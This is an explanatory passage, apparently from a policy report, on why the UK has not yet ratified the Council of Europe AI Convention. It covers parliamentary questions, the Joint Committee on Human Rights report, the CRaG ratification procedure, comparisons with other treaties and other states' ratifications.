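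The government has turned to a different law for now. On the day of that speech, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the Lords, against AI-driven cyber attacks and loss of control over AI systems. His statement also covered model testing, cyber defence and plans for incidents involving AI agents, but did not mention an AI Bill or the AI Convention.

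A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent them from recurring (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever in the world they are. If that reading is right, the clause would give the state part of the testing power that the JCHR found missing. But security is only a small part of what the AI Convention covers, and a stronger cyber law would not ensure that people are told when an algorithm has helped to refuse them a flat.

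### Requests for a plan

Clement-Jones had been asking about implementation for more than a year before his exchange with Lloyd. In a Lords debate on 20 March 2025 marking 75 years of the ECHR (Hansard, *European Convention on Human Rights*, 2025), he said that "a framework is only as good as its implementation". He noted that the Ministry of Justice had repeated in a report to the JCHR its promise of enhanced laws, and he asked what the promise meant. He also asked how the government would amend UK law to fit the treaty, what extra powers and money regulators would receive, and who would monitor the effects of AI on vulnerable groups. He urged ministers to publish a comprehensive implementation plan.

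Clement-Jones tried again on 3 February 2026. Lloyd had praised the treaty a few days earlier as "a clear international baseline", and Clement-Jones, in Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), replied "Fine words" and asked what plans the government was making to implement it. Leong listed the international bodies that Britain works with, including the Council of Europe, but did not mention a plan. Clement-Jones declares an interest as an adviser to the law firm DLA Piper on AI regulation, but any official preparing for ratification would have to answer the same questions. Narayan's remarks three weeks later suggest that officials had at least begun that work.

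### The Joint Committee's report

The most thorough challenge came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Its inquiry began in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and Narayan. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the committee found that many laws may already apply to AI, but that the legal landscape as a whole is "patchy and confused" and no single body coordinates the regulators.

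Some of the evidence was about harms that the AI Convention addresses. The committee heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

The committee called for an AI Bill and an independent regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee wanted the Bill to give full effect to the AI Convention. That would reverse the position Vallance took in October 2024, when he kept the two separate. The Bill would also place duties on everyone in the supply chain, from designers to users, in proportion to their role and the risk. In practice, these duties would largely answer the question Narayan left open about private companies.

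Much of the committee's proposal goes beyond what the AI Convention requires, including its bans on subliminal techniques and on inferring people's emotions, and its requirement for prior approval of high-risk systems. The committee also wanted to ban the development of very powerful AI that risks causing widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control. A minister could therefore reject most of the committee's 20 recommendations and still ratify in good faith, as long as some other arrangement dealt with notice, documentation and risk.

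In February, Narayan had told the committee why the government opposed a general law. He argued that ministers regulate better when they can name a particular harm, and that static rules may suit AI badly. For example, he said, when the government found that some AI chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, it sought powers in another Bill to bring them in. It has also banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. This method can work quickly once a harm is visible, but it is less suited to a biased score that nobody knows about. The AI Convention's documentation duties exist for such cases.

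The government had until 14 November 2026, two months, to respond to the report, and it missed the deadline. On 17 November, ten organisations, including Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE and the Public Law Project, complained in a letter to Burnham. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) republished the letter on 1 December, with no sign of a reply by then. The organisations asked for an AI Bill that, among other things, "ratifies" the AI Convention. Strictly, a Bill cannot ratify a treaty, because ratification is an act of the government, but it could make the changes to domestic law that ministers promised in September 2024. The government has yet to say what those changes are.

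## What stands between signature and ratification

In its September 2024 press release, the Ministry of Justice said that changes to British law would come after ratification. The UK usually makes any necessary changes first, so that it isn't in breach of a treaty when the treaty becomes binding. The government could reconcile the two by arguing that current law already meets the AI Convention's minimum requirements and that the improvements can follow, but it would have to make that case to Parliament.

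### From Whitehall to Strasbourg

Government officials first compare each article with existing law and list what is missing. For the AI Convention, they must also decide on an approach to the private-sector clause, which the UK has to declare by the time it ratifies. The UK cannot exclude difficult articles, because the convention allows reservations (formal exclusions) only for federal states, and the UK is not one. By contrast, when the UK in 2022 ratified the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women, it entered a reservation on residence permits for migrant victims.

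Ministers would then consult the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These governments can't veto ratification, because treaty-making is the UK government's responsibility, but they carry out treaty duties in the fields they control. Those fields include health, local government and, in Scotland and Northern Ireland, policing. If Police Scotland used facial recognition, for example, Scottish institutions would do much of the compliance work. If the treaty required new legislation in a devolved field, Westminster would normally ask for the devolved legislature's consent, though it can legally proceed without it. Article 32 also lets a state specify which territories the treaty covers, so the UK government would have to ask Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and the overseas territories whether they want to be included.

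Parliament becomes involved only at this point, when a minister lays the treaty and an explanatory memorandum before both Houses under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 (CRaG). Parliament then has 21 sitting days to object, starting with the next sitting day. Only days when both Houses sit count, so the period usually lasts five or six weeks in term and much longer over a summer recess. A minister can extend it by up to 21 more sitting days. The Lords International Agreements Committee examines treaties laid under the Act, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights would probably take an interest in this one, but the Act guarantees neither a debate nor a vote.

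If neither House votes against the treaty in time, the government may ratify. The two Houses have very different powers to object:

- If only the Lords vote against, a minister has to lay a statement explaining why the treaty should go ahead anyway, and the government may then ratify.
- If the Commons vote against, the minister's statement starts a new period of 21 sitting days, in which the Commons can object again. They can repeat this indefinitely.

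In January 2024, the Lords voted by 214 to 171 that the government should not ratify the asylum treaty with Rwanda until its safeguards were working. The government ratified it three months later. The Commons can legally block a treaty indefinitely, but the government controls most of its timetable and usually has a majority, so opponents may never get a vote.

Neither House can amend the convention or make a minister lay it before Parliament. The procedure can hold back a government that wants to ratify, but it doesn't help a peer like Lord Clement-Jones, who wants a reluctant or slow government to do so.

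The last step is a formality in which the Foreign Secretary signs an instrument of ratification and the UK deposits it with the Council of Europe's Secretary General. If the AI Convention were already in force, it would bind the UK from the first day of the month following the end of a three-month period after the deposit, so a deposit on 10 March 2027 would take effect on 1 July.

The government has almost certainly not reached the parliamentary stage. Tweaty Twacker, an automated list of treaties laid before Parliament, has no entry for the AI Convention between late October 2025 and late January 2026. That period is only three months, and later statements are better evidence. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan still called the treatment of private companies an open question, which a memorandum would have had to answer. In June Clement-Jones asked Baroness Lloyd what steps the government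 would take, which he would hardly have needed to do if a memorandum existed. There has been no sign of one since.

### Why a ratified treaty still needs domestic law

Ratification would create obligations between the UK and the other Parties, but no new rights that anyone in Britain could enforce in court. Ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown holds without an Act of Parliament, but only Parliament can change domestic law. If signing a treaty could create legal rights, ministers would be legislating without Parliament. British courts therefore give a treaty no direct effect in domestic law until an Act provides for it.

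The ECHR is the best-known example. The UK ratified it in 1951, but until the Human Rights Act took effect in October 2000, people could not sue in a British court for a breach of it. For most of that time, they had to take their claims to Strasbourg. The AI Convention has no court of its own, so a rejected job applicant who wanted to rely on Article 14 would not have that option.

A ratified treaty can still influence how courts read an ambiguous statute, because judges presume that Parliament meant to respect the UK's international obligations. A court might, for example, use the AI Convention to help decide whether an official's glance at a risk score counts as "meaningful" involvement. But where the statute is clear, judges must apply it, even if doing so puts the UK in breach of the treaty.

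Parliament could implement the treaty by creating a specific statutory right, such as a right to know when an algorithm has contributed to a decision, and leaving the rest to regulators and guidance. What goes into statute matters a great deal to individuals, because they can enforce a statutory right but usually cannot enforce guidance.

### What ministers have said about timing

Ministers have never given a date for ratification. Lord Vallance came closest to describing a path in October 2024, five and a half weeks after the signing, when the process had barely started. He told peers that the government would bring the treaty forward "in the usual way" and that "it will not happen overnight". He also promised "consideration in Committee as it is laid before Parliament", according to Parallel Parliament.

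Sixteen months later, there was still no date for ratification. On 3 February 2026, Clement-Jones also asked when the UK would ratify, and Lord Leong did not mention ratification in his reply, according to Hansard.

Two less noticed reports come from the Ministry of Justice, which reports regularly to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on how the government has responded to human rights judgments and on wider human rights developments. The ministry covered the AI Convention in its November 2024 report. In the equivalent section of its December 2025 report, it omitted the AI Convention but said that work was under way to ratify another Council of Europe treaty, on the protection of lawyers. The UK had signed that treaty in 2025, after signing the AI Convention.

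The omission is weak evidence that the AI Convention had become a lower priority. The reports are mainly about court judgments, and a section on the year's developments is more likely to mention a treaty signed that year. The lawyers' treaty also falls clearly within the ministry's own field, whereas technology ministers now answer most questions about the AI Convention. Two months after the December report, Narayan told the JCHR that the work of implementation was "pretty extensive", so officials had not abandoned it. At most, the omission suggests that the ministry had no progress it wanted to announce.

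The ministers responsible for the treaty have also changed. On 5 September 2025, exactly a year after the signing, Keir Starmer moved Shabana Mahmood to the Home Office and Peter Kyle to the business department, so the two ministers who had presented the treaty to the public left the posts from which they could push it. Andy Burnham's arrival as Prime Minister in July 2026 had no legal effect on the signature, which commits the state rather than the minister who gives it. The government could have used the change to restate or drop its plans, but it seems to have done neither. Narayan provides continuity because he had worked on the treaty before his promotion in July. But he did not mention it in his October statement to Parliament on AI policy, and he appears to have said nothing publicly about it since Burnham took office.

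### How long other treaties have taken

The government can give an expected ratification date when it wants to, as it did for the treaty setting up an International Claims Commission for Ukraine, which will assess claims for damage caused by Russia's invasion. The UK signed that treaty on 16 December 2025 (Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2025)), and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office put the text before Parliament in April 2026 (*Convention Establishing International Claims Commission Ukraine* (2026)). When the Conservative peer Baroness Coffey asked that October when the UK would ratify, Lord Wood of Anfield said the government expected to do so in spring 2027, subject to domestic implementation and CRaG scrutiny (UK Parliament's *International Claims Commission* (2026)).

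That would be about sixteen months after signature, whereas more than two years have already passed since the UK signed the AI Convention. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Ukraine treaty sets up one body for one purpose and the war makes it urgent, while the AI Convention affects every public service. But ministers can give a target before they finish the domestic work, as Lord Wood did while both conditions still applied.

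Older Council of Europe treaties on protecting people from abuse are closer in kind, since they too required changes across several areas of law.

| Treaty | UK signed | Laid before Parliament | UK ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse of children (Lanzarote Convention) | May 2008 | April 2018 | June 2018 |
| Violence against women (Istanbul Convention) | June 2012 | May 2022 | July 2022 |
| AI Convention | September 2024 | No sign of it | No date |
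| Claims commission for Ukraine | December 2025 | Text presented April 2026 | Expected spring 2027 |

In both older cases, the UK took about ten years after signing to bring the treaty to Parliament, then a little over two months to ratify it. The Istanbul Convention was delayed largely because the UK had to change criminal law, including in Northern Ireland, so that British courts could try certain offences committed abroad. Two treaties are a small sample, and the AI Convention does not require such specific legal changes. Still, these cases suggest that a published plan or a consultation would be a better sign of progress than a date for the parliamentary stage, which is short once the domestic work is done.

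Switzerland has been more open than the UK about its plans and timetable. It signed the AI Convention in March 2025, six months after the UK, and its government had already decided to ratify. According to Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, officials are drafting a law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, and will consult on it in spring 2027. Swiss ratification is therefore probably at least a couple of years away, and may well come after the UK's.

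### Who else has ratified

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and takes effect after a three-month wait. It has two. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The UK signed a different treaty that day, on co-producing television series (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first member state to ratify on 28 October, less than eleven months after signing (Council of Europe). The Council of Europe's list for November, which runs to the 9th, has no further entry for the treaty.

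Some published accounts misreport the treaty's ratification status. In August 2025, Werner updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) to say that the UK, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would enter into force that November. None of the three had ratified it, and France had not signed it in its own name.

The EU moved fairly quickly. The European Commission sent its proposal to the EU's member governments in June 2025, and the European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Unlike the UK, the EU had already passed the AI Act, which it could cite as its means of implementing the convention, so ratification required very little new law.

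The EU's ratification does not count towards the three required from member states, since the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Its 27 countries are members, but they have left this treaty to the EU. In practice, the two member-state ratifications still needed will have to come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of these have signed, including Bosnia, and the UK is the most populous of them. A British ratification would therefore do more to bring the treaty into force than a Canadian or Japanese one, which could count only towards the total of five.

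The treaty can enter into force without the UK. Several of the remaining signatories, such as Albania, Moldova and Montenegro, want to join the EU and are adapting their laws to its rules anyway. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein follow much EU market law through the European Economic Area. If three of these countries ratified early in 2027, the treaty could be in force by that summer.

The United States is much less likely to help. It signed under President Biden on the same day as the UK, and had neither ratified nor renounced the treaty by June 2026, according to Overheid.nl's record. President Trump's administration has opposed international regulation of AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The United States and the UK both declined to sign the summit's declaration, while Canada and Japan signed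 the AI Convention the same day. US ratification would normally need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and there is no sign that Trump plans to seek it.

In October 2024 the Conservative peer Lord Kirkhope asked Vallance whether the UK could strike the right balance between America's free approach and Europe's strict one. Vallance replied that the United States and the EU had both signed. Two years later the EU had ratified but the United States had not, which weakens this early argument from ministers. A British government that ratified would be joining a mainly European group. That may make the treaty less attractive to ministers who want to stay close to Washington on AI, though it is no legal obstacle.

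### If the treaty takes effect without the UK

Even after the convention enters into force, it would not bind the UK unless the UK had ratified it. As a signatory, the UK would have only a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It would not have to report to the other countries or designate an oversight body.

The UK would lose influence, however, if the treaty came into force before it ratified. For now, a Council of Europe committee on digital technologies, CDNET, looks after the treaty and encourages countries to ratify it, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*. All 46 member states can take part in such committees, whether or not they have ratified. Once the treaty is in force, the Conference of the Parties, made up of the Parties' representatives, takes over. It will adopt its rules of procedure and make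 the first recommendations on what the treaty's vaguer phrases mean. The UK might be able to attend as an observer, but it could not vote.

Those early decisions may matter more than usual because the negotiators left so much of the text open. If the Conference settled on a stricter reading of the seven principles than British officials had in 2025, and did so before the UK joined, the UK would later be ratifying a treaty whose accepted meaning others had decided. The UK would still sit on the Committee of Ministers, which has to approve any amendment, but the Conference can recommend an interpretation without amending the text.

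Waiting would let a cautious government see how the first Parties treat private companies, and how hard the Conference presses them, before choosing its own approach. But Baroness Chapman argued for signing Council of Europe treaties on the grounds that they let the UK shape international norms, and for this treaty that would soon require a seat in the Conference.
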